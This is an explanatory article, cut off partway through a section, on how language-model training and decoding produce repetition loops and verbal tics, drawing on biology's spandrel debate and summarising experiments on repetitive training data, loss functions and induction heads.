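# Repetition and other unintended habits that training leaves in language models

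## How a language model gets its habits, and what counts as a byproduct

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots run on these networks, and so do newer reasoning models, which write out their working, sometimes pages of it, before answering. Both have habits that no developer planned. Some models repeat a phrase until they reach a length limit. Some overuse certain words, or fill their working with words that seem to serve no purpose. Researchers have tried to find out where these habits come from, and whether training rewarded them or they are byproducts of something else.

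Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains loops with an invented example. A model writes "The main reason is" twice in a row. Both copies are now part of the text it has to continue, which can make a third more likely, and the repetition may go on indefinitely. Verbal tics are milder. ChatGPT used the word "delve" so often that many readers came to treat it as a mark of machine writing, though a single use would have gone unnoticed. Another released model developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

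### Tokens, probabilities and loops

The text a model reads and writes comes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training starts from existing text. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The average penalty over a text of $n$ tokens is

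$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The penalty at a given position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave that token 0.05. The program then changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Lowering $L$ makes the training text more probable under the model, which is why $L$ is called the maximum-likelihood loss.

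The formula doesn't measure how well the model's own writing reads. In training, every prediction follows genuine text, but in use, the model's predictions follow its own earlier output. Engineers call this mismatch exposure bias. Raschka points out that one weak choice can lead the model into a context that rarely appeared in training.

To get text out of the probabilities, a program needs a rule for choosing tokens, and applying that rule is decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other methods draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The adjustment raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. Suppose that only four tokens could follow "The main reason is":

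| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| that | 50% | 68% |
| the | 30% | 25% |
| cost | 15% | 6% |
| simple | 5% | 1% |

At temperature 0.1, "that" would have a probability of more than 99%. Temperature zero is by convention the same as greedy decoding. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

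Whether a model stays in a loop depends heavily on the decoding method. Suppose a repeated phrase is four tokens long and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9. Random sampling at temperature 1 will produce ten more copies in a row only about 1.5% of the time, since $0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$. Greedy decoding will produce them every time. But if repetition raises each probability to 0.99, random sampling will also produce all ten copies about two-thirds of the time. This rise in probability with each repetition is called self-reinforcement, and it explains why a little randomness often breaks a loop early on but is much less effective later.

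Raschka warns that too much randomness produces improbable text that degenerates in a different way. Another common remedy is to penalize tokens that have already appeared, but this also penalizes the names, punctuation and code identifiers that ordinary writing often repeats. A rule against repeating any exact run of words stops verbatim copying, but a model can still make the same point in new words.

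Some loops have nothing to do with training. Raschka's list of causes includes generation code that appends the whole answer to the context a second time, and a wrong end-of-turn token, which can leave the model writing both sides of a conversation endlessly. As a rough test, he suggests comparing decoding methods. If greedy decoding loops but moderate random sampling usually escapes, the decoding settings are probably part of the problem. If every method loops on many different prompts, the cause is more likely to be the model, its data or the template around the prompt. A software bug can produce output that looks exactly like a trained habit, so this check should come before any theory about what training rewarded.

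### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a modern chatbot or reasoning model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, drawn from web pages, books and code. It applies the loss above, which scores single tokens. Some tendency to copy lowers this loss because real documents contain repetition. A name in the first line of an article will probably appear again later, so the model does better if it raises that name's probability.

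Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. The model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models, including any mannerisms those answers share. According to Raschka, duplicate records, synthetic answers from a template, and many examples with the same headings or transition phrases all raise the probability of those patterns. This happens whether or not anyone liked the phrases.

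Training on human preferences changes the unit of scoring. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each answer a number $r$ such that the difference between two numbers predicts the human choice, commonly through

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Each score applies to the whole answer. A rater who preferred answer A may have liked its accuracy, warmth or length, but the comparison does not record which.

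Reasoning models go through a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes many complete attempts, or rollouts, each with a chain of thought (the written working) and a final answer. A program checks the final answer and returns, in the simplest case, a one or a zero. The basic update is

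$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $R$ for the reward of this rollout, $b$ for a baseline such as the average reward of the other attempts, and $y_t$ for the tokens the model wrote. The factor $(R - b)$ is the same for every token. If a rollout of 2,000 tokens ends in the right answer and beats the baseline, the update pushes up the probability of all 2,000, including the sentence that found the solution and any filler around it. Deciding which parts of an answer deserve the credit is the problem of credit assignment, and this formula makes no attempt at it within a single rollout. Filler that turns up equally often in good and bad attempts should gain nothing on average, but a training run takes a finite number of samples.

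Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In its simplest form, the large model generates a lot of text and the small model learns from it with the ordinary next-token loss, so training again scores individual tokens. If the large model has a pointless habit, that habit is part of the target, and the small model gets a lower loss by reproducing it.

### Spandrels, vestiges and co-option

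Biologists have argued for decades about traits that natural selection did not directly favor, and language model researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. The most popular borrowed term, "spandrel", comes from *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches that meet at right angles when builders set a dome on them. The spaces result from this structure, whether or not anyone decorates them. In St Mark's in Venice, each spandrel holds a mosaic with an evangelist above and a man pouring water from a pitcher below, which fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it.

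Gould and Lewontin wanted their colleagues to stop explaining every trait by its present usefulness, and one of their examples is a study of bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near nests and found that the resident male attacked it and his own mate less often after the eggs were laid. He concluded that males guard against cuckoldry when it matters. Gould and Lewontin point out that he had shown the same birds the same dummy three times, and that the males may simply have recognised it. Showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished between the two explanations. Another team repeated the work on a related species, found no such behaviour, and still declared both sets of results consistent with evolutionary theory. Similarly, a reader who sees a language model write "wait" forty times in its working can easily think of a useful purpose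 the word might serve.

According to *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, biologists still dispute the merits of the 1979 paper, but the concept has survived. *Phenotypic spandrel* (François, Hemery and colleagues, 2015) gives a case from computer simulation, which is closer to machine learning than the cathedral example is. Immune cells have to respond to even a few molecules whose binding quality is above a threshold and ignore any number below it. In networks that evolved in simulation to do this, molecules below the threshold always came to suppress the response to those above it, although the simulation did not explicitly select for this trait.

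The paper proves that this had to happen. Suppose the cell responds when some internal output reaches $\Theta$. If quantity is to make no difference, molecules of exactly the threshold quality must produce an output of $\Theta$ no matter how many there are. Output rises with quality, so if the molecules added to these are of slightly lower quality, the output falls below $\Theta$ and the cell stops responding. The proof assumes that the output varies smoothly, so it does not apply to a cell that could somehow register only its best-binding molecule. Few habits of language models have a proof like this behind them, so "spandrel" is a looser term when applied to them.

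Some researchers use "spandrel" more narrowly, only for purposeless repeated words in a chain of thought. In biology, a spandrel may be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model of human evolution in which selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles and the large brain is a byproduct. A spandrel also doesn't have to look accidental. *Emergence of scale-free syntax networks* (Corominas Murtra, Valverde and Solé, 2007) lists well-defined, non-random features among the marks of a spandrel. The regularity of a model's tic is therefore weak evidence that the tic has a purpose.

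A vestige has a different history, because it once had a use. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* notes that Darwin knew of such rudimentary organs. The tiny forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* are close to an example. Gould and Lewontin describe them as reduced versions of limbs that worked normally in its ancestors, and suspect that they shrank as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. The animal probably used them for something, but that use would not explain why they got so small.

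Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, named what happens when such a feature becomes useful. They criticized biologists for using "adaptation" to mean both a feature that selection built for its present role and a feature that is useful now, however it arose. Co-option is the step by which an existing feature takes on a new use, whether or not it began as an adaptation. A filler word in a model's working could be co-opted in the same way. It might start as an accident and later come to mark the point where the model checks a result. Removing it would then do harm, even though it arose by accident.

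### Selection for and selection of

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a more precise distinction, between what is selected and what is selected *for*. He illustrated it with a child's toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy is a closed container of red, yellow and green balls, in which the red balls are always the largest and the green balls always the smallest. The container has several disks inside, with large holes in the top disk and smaller holes in the lower ones. If all the balls start at the top and someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. The toy has selected green balls and small balls, since they are the same balls, but it has selected *for* smallness only, because the balls got through the holes by being small.

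*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it do better on average than individuals without it, and selection for the trait when having it *causes* them to do better. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. There was selection for the pumping, and the noise came with it.

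*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) gives the test for this distinction. A small ball of another colour would still have fallen through, but a large green one would not have. The test works only if each property can occur without the other, so it cannot separate being red from being coloured, because every red ball is coloured.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that if two traits always occur together, a mindless process cannot favour one over the other, so there is no fact about which of them it selected for. Sober replies that causes are facts whether or not any mind attends to them, and that experiments can reveal them. An experimenter could muffle an animal's heart while letting it pump, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see how the animal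 fares. This seems right, and it is encouraging for language models, because a researcher can rerun a small training experiment with a phrase removed far more easily than a biologist can rerun evolution.

They also objected that what a sieve selects for depends on whether its user wants the fine flour or the large gold nuggets. Sober grants that someone has to decide which end of the toy counts as winning. In reinforcement learning, the developer decides this by writing the reward. Anyone can read the rule when a program checks a sum, but when the reward comes from a network trained on human preferences, even the developer may not know everything that raises it.

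Selection need not filter anything out, so the picture of a sieve can mislead. Luque (2016) makes this point in *From Toys to Games*, which replaces the toy sieve with a game in which blue balls multiply faster than red ones and no ball disappears. Training resembles the game more than the sieve. It keeps one network and shifts the probabilities of what that network writes, so a useless phrase can gradually become more common without passing a test at any single moment.

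### Intention and reward

People who call a habit accidental often confuse whether the developer intended it with whether training rewarded the habit itself, in Sober's sense that the habit caused a higher score or a lower loss. A habit can be intended or unintended, and rewarded or unrewarded, and all four combinations occur.

| | Training rewarded the trait itself | Training did not reward the trait itself |
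|---|---|---|
| **The developer intended it** | Correct final answers, after training on checkable maths problems | Readable working, after a reinforcement stage that scored only final answers |
| **The developer did not intend it** | Long-winded answers, where human raters preferred the longer of two | An endless loop of "The main reason is" |

A byproduct is a trait that training produced or strengthened even though the trait itself did not earn reward or lower the loss. Developers may welcome some byproducts. Long-windedness is not a byproduct if raters chose answers for their length, because training then selected for length, even if nobody wanted long-winded answers. A loop caused by a bug in the generation code is not a byproduct either, because training did not cause it.

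A habit's category can change from one training stage to the next. For example, a phrase that merely accompanied right answers during a large model's reinforcement learning is a byproduct of that stage. If a developer then distils that model into a smaller one, training rewards the small model for writing the phrase, because doing so lowers its loss.

Which cell a trait belongs in also depends on how one describes the trait. Gould and Lewontin's example is the human chin, which seems to have a purpose until one describes it as the place where two growth fields in the jaw meet. Looping is similar. Pretraining rewards a tendency to copy earlier text, because copying often predicts the next word correctly, and a loop consists entirely of copying. But documents in the training data seldom repeat one sentence for pages, so a model that expects them to will usually have a higher loss. Training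 may therefore have rewarded "repetition" if the word means copying, but not if it means looping.

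## Training experiments on repetitive text and repetitive models

To test whether training rewards looping itself or only the copying that loops consist of, researchers change the training text or the loss and see whether the resulting model loops more or less. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used models about the size of GPT-2. They are old by current standards, and looping has since reappeared in reasoning models that were trained very differently. But small models take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times, changing one thing each time, which is hard to do with a large model.

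### Why the likeliest text is dull

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) compared decoding methods on one fixed network, GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million weights, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave it the openings of web pages from outside its training data and let it continue each for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase of two or more tokens at least three times in a row. They also calculated each text's perplexity, $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

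| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Every row except the first comes from the same network, so the decoding method alone changed the looping rate from under 1% to over 70%. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable, looped less than greedy decoding, possibly in part because its texts got shorter as the number of candidates grew. Random sampling almost never looped, but its text became nonsensical, and one sample mentioned an animal called the "umidauda".

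Even a good model's most probable text is bad, because people's writing regularly departs from the most predictable word, and a text that never does so is unlike anything people write. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a real sequence will contain about 40 tails. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that these departures are intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models trained with the same word-by-word loss would solve the problem.

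The coin analogy explains bland text better than it explains loops, because a coin's hundredth toss is no more likely to be heads than its first. But when Holtzman and colleagues gave a language model repeated copies of "I don't know", the phrase's probability rose with each copy. The same happened with most phrases they tried, including random ones.

### Measuring self-reinforcement

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on whole sentences. The researchers used a model with 750 million weights, trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability it gave to every word in every copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they could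 compare the probability of "oranges" after the first "I love" with its probability after the second. Because the researchers supplied the copies themselves, the copies must have caused any rise in probability.

They used three measures: the average probability of the words in a copy, the share of words more probable than in the first copy, and the share that were both more probable than at first and the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would therefore write. They had three findings:

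- A single earlier copy was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of the words, even in random strings.
- All three measures kept climbing with further copies and then levelled off.
- Sentences that were more probable to begin with climbed faster and soon reached a high level, while random strings lagged behind.

The last finding helps explain why greedy decoding does so badly. It writes highly probable sentences, which are the ones most prone to self-reinforcement. The model can hardly have learned these loops by imitation, because only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut: when the current words have occurred before, copy whatever came next. (Later work on network internals identified attention components, the induction heads, that do this.)

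Their remedy, DITTO, trains the model further on sentences repeated until they fill its input. If $p_n$ is the probability of a word in one copy and $p_{n-1}$ its probability in the copy before, the penalty is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - |\,p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\bigr)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is zero when a word's probability halves with each copy of the sentence, for example from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. Half of the updates used this penalty, and the rest used the ordinary loss. After this training, repeating a sentence made it less probable. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, still above the 0.01% found in human text.

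Perplexity on genuine text fell from 25.7 to 24.3, so the model lost much of its tendency to loop without predicting any less well. This is what one would expect if looping had never lowered the loss, and it fits the idea that looping is a byproduct of copying. But it doesn't show where the tendency came from, since a penalty on repetition would probably reduce repetition whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues accept this, and leave open what roles the network's architecture and language itself play.

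### Words that many words lead to

An earlier theory blamed language. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, treated text as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table $B$ then describes the whole model, with $B_{ij}$ the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The inflow of a word is the sum of its column:

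$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i B_{ij}$$

Inflow is not the same as frequency. A word can be frequent because one very common word leads to it, but it has high inflow only if many different words lead to it with high probability. Take a vocabulary of three words:

| Current word | Next is "and" | Next is "cats" | Next is "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cats | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| dogs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
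| **Inflow** | **1.8** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

Starting from "and", the chance of returning to "and" two words later is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. In an even chain, where every word leads to each of the other two with probability 0.5, all inflows are 1 and the chance is 0.5. The chance of going round the same two-word loop twice, as in "and cats and cats and", is $2 \times 0.45^2$ (about 41%) in the table and $2 \times 0.25^2$ (about 13%) in the even chain.

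To cover loops of every length, Fu and colleagues define a score they call the average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up, over all words, the chance that a chain starting at a word is back at that word after $2k$ steps, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a word, which is 2 here. $R$ is 1.69 for the table and 1.29 for the even chain (despite its name, it can exceed one). Greedy decoding is an extreme case because each word has exactly one successor, so a never-ending chain over three words must return to an earlier word within three steps and then repeat the same cycle forever.

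Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an upper bound on $R$ grows with inflow. A higher bound does not guarantee a higher $R$, so they also checked machine translations and found that those with more high-inflow pairs contained more repetition. Their remedy merges such pairs, like "involved in", into single tokens. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of text in repeated snippets to 29%, from 37% with top-p sampling at a similar perplexity. Human judges scored the two methods almost equally on repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. Some repetition remains with the remedy, and one sample states four times that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom.

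A bigger problem is that Fu and colleagues assume the next word depends only on the current one. In a Markov chain, "oranges" is exactly as probable after the tenth "I love" as after the first, so self-reinforcement cannot happen, which is why Xu and colleagues object to the assumption. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models whose probabilities differ from a Markov chain's by small random errors that average zero, but such errors don't account for the steady rise in probability that defines self-reinforcement.

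Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, then tested the remedy. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one. "The cat sat on the cat sat on" has seven such sequences, of which four are distinct, so it scores 3/7, or 43%. Greedy output from their unmodified model scored 47.1%. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered this to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a passage affected about a quarter as many words and did nearly as well, at 43.6%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised the score to 52.4%. So the merging seems to have worked mainly by removing repetition from the training text. This fits *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), in which 13 models' predictions ended up at common tokens rather than specially high-inflow ones.

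### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues believe that repetition in the training text is the more basic cause. They collected Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal documents, biomedical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted each of these five collections by repetition score, cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate small GPT-2 on each part. Within every collection, more repetitive text tended to produce a more repetitive model. The models' repetition scores were more than ten times those of the training text. But equally repetitive text from different collections could give different results, so something besides the repetition score must matter.

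Sorting documents is a weak test because repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways. A better test keeps the documents the same and interferes with attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens to predict the next. During training, Li and colleagues found every two-word sequence that occurred more than once in a passage and, 60% of the time, hid all its occurrences from attention. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but often without access to the earlier copies. As a control, they hid the same number of random words. The table gives the repetition scores under greedy decoding, with nothing hidden.

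| Collection | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal documents | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The control rules out the possibility that any damage to attention would have had the same effect. This is strong evidence that models loop because they learned to rely on earlier copies. However, the experiment changed whether copying helped the model predict the text, not the text itself, so the result is as much evidence about what the loss rewards as about the data.

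Copying also helps models predict genuine text. Hiding repeated words raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.0 to 28.3, while hiding random words raised it only to 23.5. Li and colleagues then examined 300 repeated phrases. About half were grammatical, such as those with articles and conjunctions, a quarter concerned the subject of the text, and a quarter were set phrases like "pair of". When they hid the earlier copy from an ordinary model, only the subject words, such as the name of a lobster in an article about it, became noticeably less probable.

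In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on three versions of Wikipedia and measured how often greedy decoding got stuck in a loop. The rate was 60% with ordinary extracts and 96% with extracts made of randomly chosen sentences, perhaps because these repeated common words even more often than real articles do. It was only 1.7% with the third version, in which the sentences were also random but any five neighbouring sentences shared at most one token, usually the full stop.

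The model trained on the third version did repeat itself. One sample contains the same sentence about a release on the iTunes Store three times in a row, but then moves on. Repeating a sentence no longer kept raising its probability, so self-reinforcement had disappeared. This suggests that models learn self-reinforcement from repetition in the training text, even when that repetition is only an accident of shuffling. This isn't a practical way to train a useful model, though, because a model also can't learn useful copying from text that never mentions its subject in two neighbouring sentences.

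### The case against the loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute repetition to two flaws in the maximum-likelihood loss. They argue that it adjusts the probabilities of all tokens with little regard for which one ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token. They also argue that it leads to exposure bias, so errors build up when a model continues its own text. In their model's greedy output, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text.

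They also found repetition when the model was given genuine text, so its own errors could not have built up. Its top choice for the next word was one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the true next word was one only 49% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than it looks, because top choices can repeat more often than the true words do even when the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose that "the" has already appeared and has a 51% chance of being the next word at every position. The model's top choice should then be "the" every time, so 100% of its top choices would be repeats.

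Guan and Huang give a more detailed account of how the loss might favour repetition. They trained a small GPT-2 on only 1,000 passages, going through them 100 times. Early on, the model's top choice was a token already in the passage at about 90% of positions. It was slower to learn to predict tokens that had not yet appeared. After 1,500 steps the loss on unseen text began to rise, which is when developers usually stop training. The model at that point continued an article about an actor by writing "the building" over and over. By step 6,000 it repeated itself only slightly more than real text does, but it was overfitting the 1,000 passages, and its continuations no longer suited the openings. Guan and Huang attribute the early repetition to neural networks learning simple patterns first, since reusing a token already in the passage is a very simple pattern.

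Their remedy, self-contrastive training, keeps an early copy of the network. Wherever the early copy wrongly predicts a repeat, training adds its scores to those of the new network, so the new network must learn to score the repeat low enough to offset them. Only the new network is then used to generate text. Under greedy decoding, the share of tokens that had occurred in the previous 16 fell from 41% to 23%, close to the 17% in human text. Over the previous 128 tokens, the share fell only from 83% to 62%, compared with 46% in human text, and the model could still get stuck in loops. The habit of copying that forms early in training therefore seems to explain much of the short-range repetition but not all of the looping. Guan and Huang do not claim to know whether the bias comes from the loss, the architecture or generating text one token at a time.

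Unlikelihood training, the remedy of Welleck and colleagues, changes the loss directly. For each position it uses

$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. $C$ contains the earlier tokens in the passage, apart from the correct next token $x_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1, a wrong earlier token adds 2.3 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The penalty doesn't apply to an earlier name when that name is the correct next token, but it does apply at every position before that. A second version has the model write continuations and penalises the tokens in any sequence it repeats.

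Xu et al. and Li et al. each tested several of these remedies on Wikipedia text with greedy decoding. They also tested ScaleGrad, which changes each training update to favour words that have not yet appeared. The figures are the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one.

| Training | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.3% | 22.9% |
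| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | not tested |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| Repeated words hidden | not tested | 2.1% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The results depend heavily on the setup. DITTO halved repetition in its inventors' experiment but reduced it by only 13% in the other team's, where ScaleGrad did far better than it had in the first. The two teams used networks of different sizes and prompts of different lengths, and either difference could have affected the results. It would be rash to rank the causes of repetition by how well the remedy for each worked in a single experiment.

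A model can repeat itself less and still have the underlying tendency to repeat. Unlikelihood training cut duplicate sentences to 0.05%, but when Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to the resulting models, they still found self-reinforcement. They also report that the texts with the fewest repeats usually had little to do with the prompt.

Li and colleagues call the loss a superficial explanation of repetition. Their model with hidden repeats learned from the ordinary loss and still rarely repeated itself, so that loss alone is not enough to produce loops. They also argue that the rival remedies work by penalising repeated words. Restricting ScaleGrad to repeated words, 19% of the total, gave a two-word repetition score of 17.5%, compared with 12.5% for the full method and 47.1% for ordinary training. But applying it to an equal number of random earlier words gave 23.0%, so most of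 the benefit did not depend on choosing the repeated words.

The dispute is partly about whether to call repetition in the training text or the ordinary loss the cause. Both are necessary, since the loss rewards copying only if the text contains repetition. Researchers have reduced looping by changing either one. Neither side has shown that the loss ever rewarded a model for continuing a loop.

### Larger models and other training

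Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with under a billion weights that learned only to predict the next token, though Li and colleagues also checked some larger ones. In the OPT family of models, repetition dropped sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion weights, but further increases helped less and less, and the 66-billion-weight model still repeated itself a lot. Holtzman and colleagues therefore underestimated how much size would help, but they were right that it would not eliminate repetition. Hiding repeated words while fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights also reduced its repetition score from 54.3% to 11.4% in Li and colleagues' tests.

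Chatbots of the time looped less than the models they were built on, possibly because developers had fine-tuned them on instructions and answers. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights and a repetition score of 47.8%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a repetition score of 5.5%, lowered the model's score to 15.1%. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences recast as instructions, which scored 10.3%, raised the model's score to 54.1%, and a mixture of the two sets gave 41.6%. The instruction format alone therefore did not stop the looping. The low repetition in Alpaca's answers may explain the drop, but those answers also differ from Wikipedia sentences in length, subject and style, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

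## Studies of the network's internals during repetition

Training experiments show that repetitive text teaches a model to copy, but not which parts of the network do the copying. To find those parts, researchers record what happens inside a trained model while it repeats itself, and they alter parts or switch them off to see whether the repetition stops. Altering a part can show that a loop depends on it, while recording can show only that the part is active during the loop. A part that a loop depends on may also do useful work elsewhere.

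### How an induction head copies

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the text and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the lists using attention heads and neurons. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight and adds information from those tokens to the current one in proportion to the weights. A neuron works on one token's numbers at a time.

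Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described attention heads that continue the pattern "A B ... A" with B. Suppose the text so far is "red fox ran past red":

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token's numbers a record of the token before it. The numbers for "fox" now include the information that "red" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, which is the second "red", with these records. The match is at "fox", so "fox" gets most of the head's attention.
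3. The head copies the identity of "fox" to the current position, which raises the probability that the next token will be "fox".

A model that only copied in this way would write "fox", "ran", "past" and "red", then repeat those four words forever. The three steps work the same way regardless of who wrote the earlier copy. They also let a model reuse a name from the start of an article or continue a format from examples in the prompt.

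Copying of this kind can even be the best possible prediction. Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings of two to eight symbols, in which a random table decided how often each symbol followed each other one. They kept replacing the table, so a model could learn about the current one only from the string itself. The models formed induction heads that in effect counted what had followed each symbol so far. With eight symbols, and every table equally likely at the outset, the ideal estimate that B comes after A is

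$$\frac{k+1}{n+8}$$

where $n$ is the number of times something has followed A and $k$ the number of times it was B. If it was B every time, the estimate is 22% after one occurrence, 61% after ten and 94% after a hundred. It rises with each copy and levels off, much like the self-reinforcement that the DITTO researchers measured. The formula is right when each copy is fresh evidence about the source of the text. In a loop, the model wrote the copies itself, so each one adds to the count without adding any information.

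Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues attributed most of this ability to them, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that other heads are responsible for it when the prompt contains worked examples of a task.

### What the circuit needs in order to form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small two-layer versions of GPT-2 on a billion tokens of English web text. To detect induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention went from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict random tokens, so a high score indicates copying.

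They also varied the share of training passages that repeated a pair of neighbouring tokens. A higher share produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of passages repeated a pair. Models that saw at most 16 tokens at a time also formed none, probably because such short passages seldom repeat a pair.

The size of the model made no difference to when the heads appeared. The number of training tokens needed was roughly

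$$N = 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of passages in each update and $C$ is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 46 million tokens, and with 512 such passages it gives 407 million. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values, in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so copying is in place almost from the start.

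These results connect the circuit to the training text. When Li and colleagues hid repeated words from attention during training, they also removed much of what seems to cause induction heads to form. This may be why their models rarely looped.

According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating whole documents many times in the training data disproportionately damages induction heads. The damage peaked within a particular range of repetition. One plausible reason is that a model that has memorised a document can continue it without copying from the earlier text. Removing duplicate documents from the training data may therefore not weaken the copying circuit, and could even protect it.

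### Starting a loop and staying in one

An induction head can explain why a loop continues, but it needs an earlier copy of the text to work from. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, examined how loops begin. They gave the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences to the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and used greedy decoding to continue each one. In 82% of cases the output ended in a cycle. They then gave the model two copies of each repeated sequence without the original context. The model wrote the same cycle again, so they could compare its internals while it produced the same words from different prompts.

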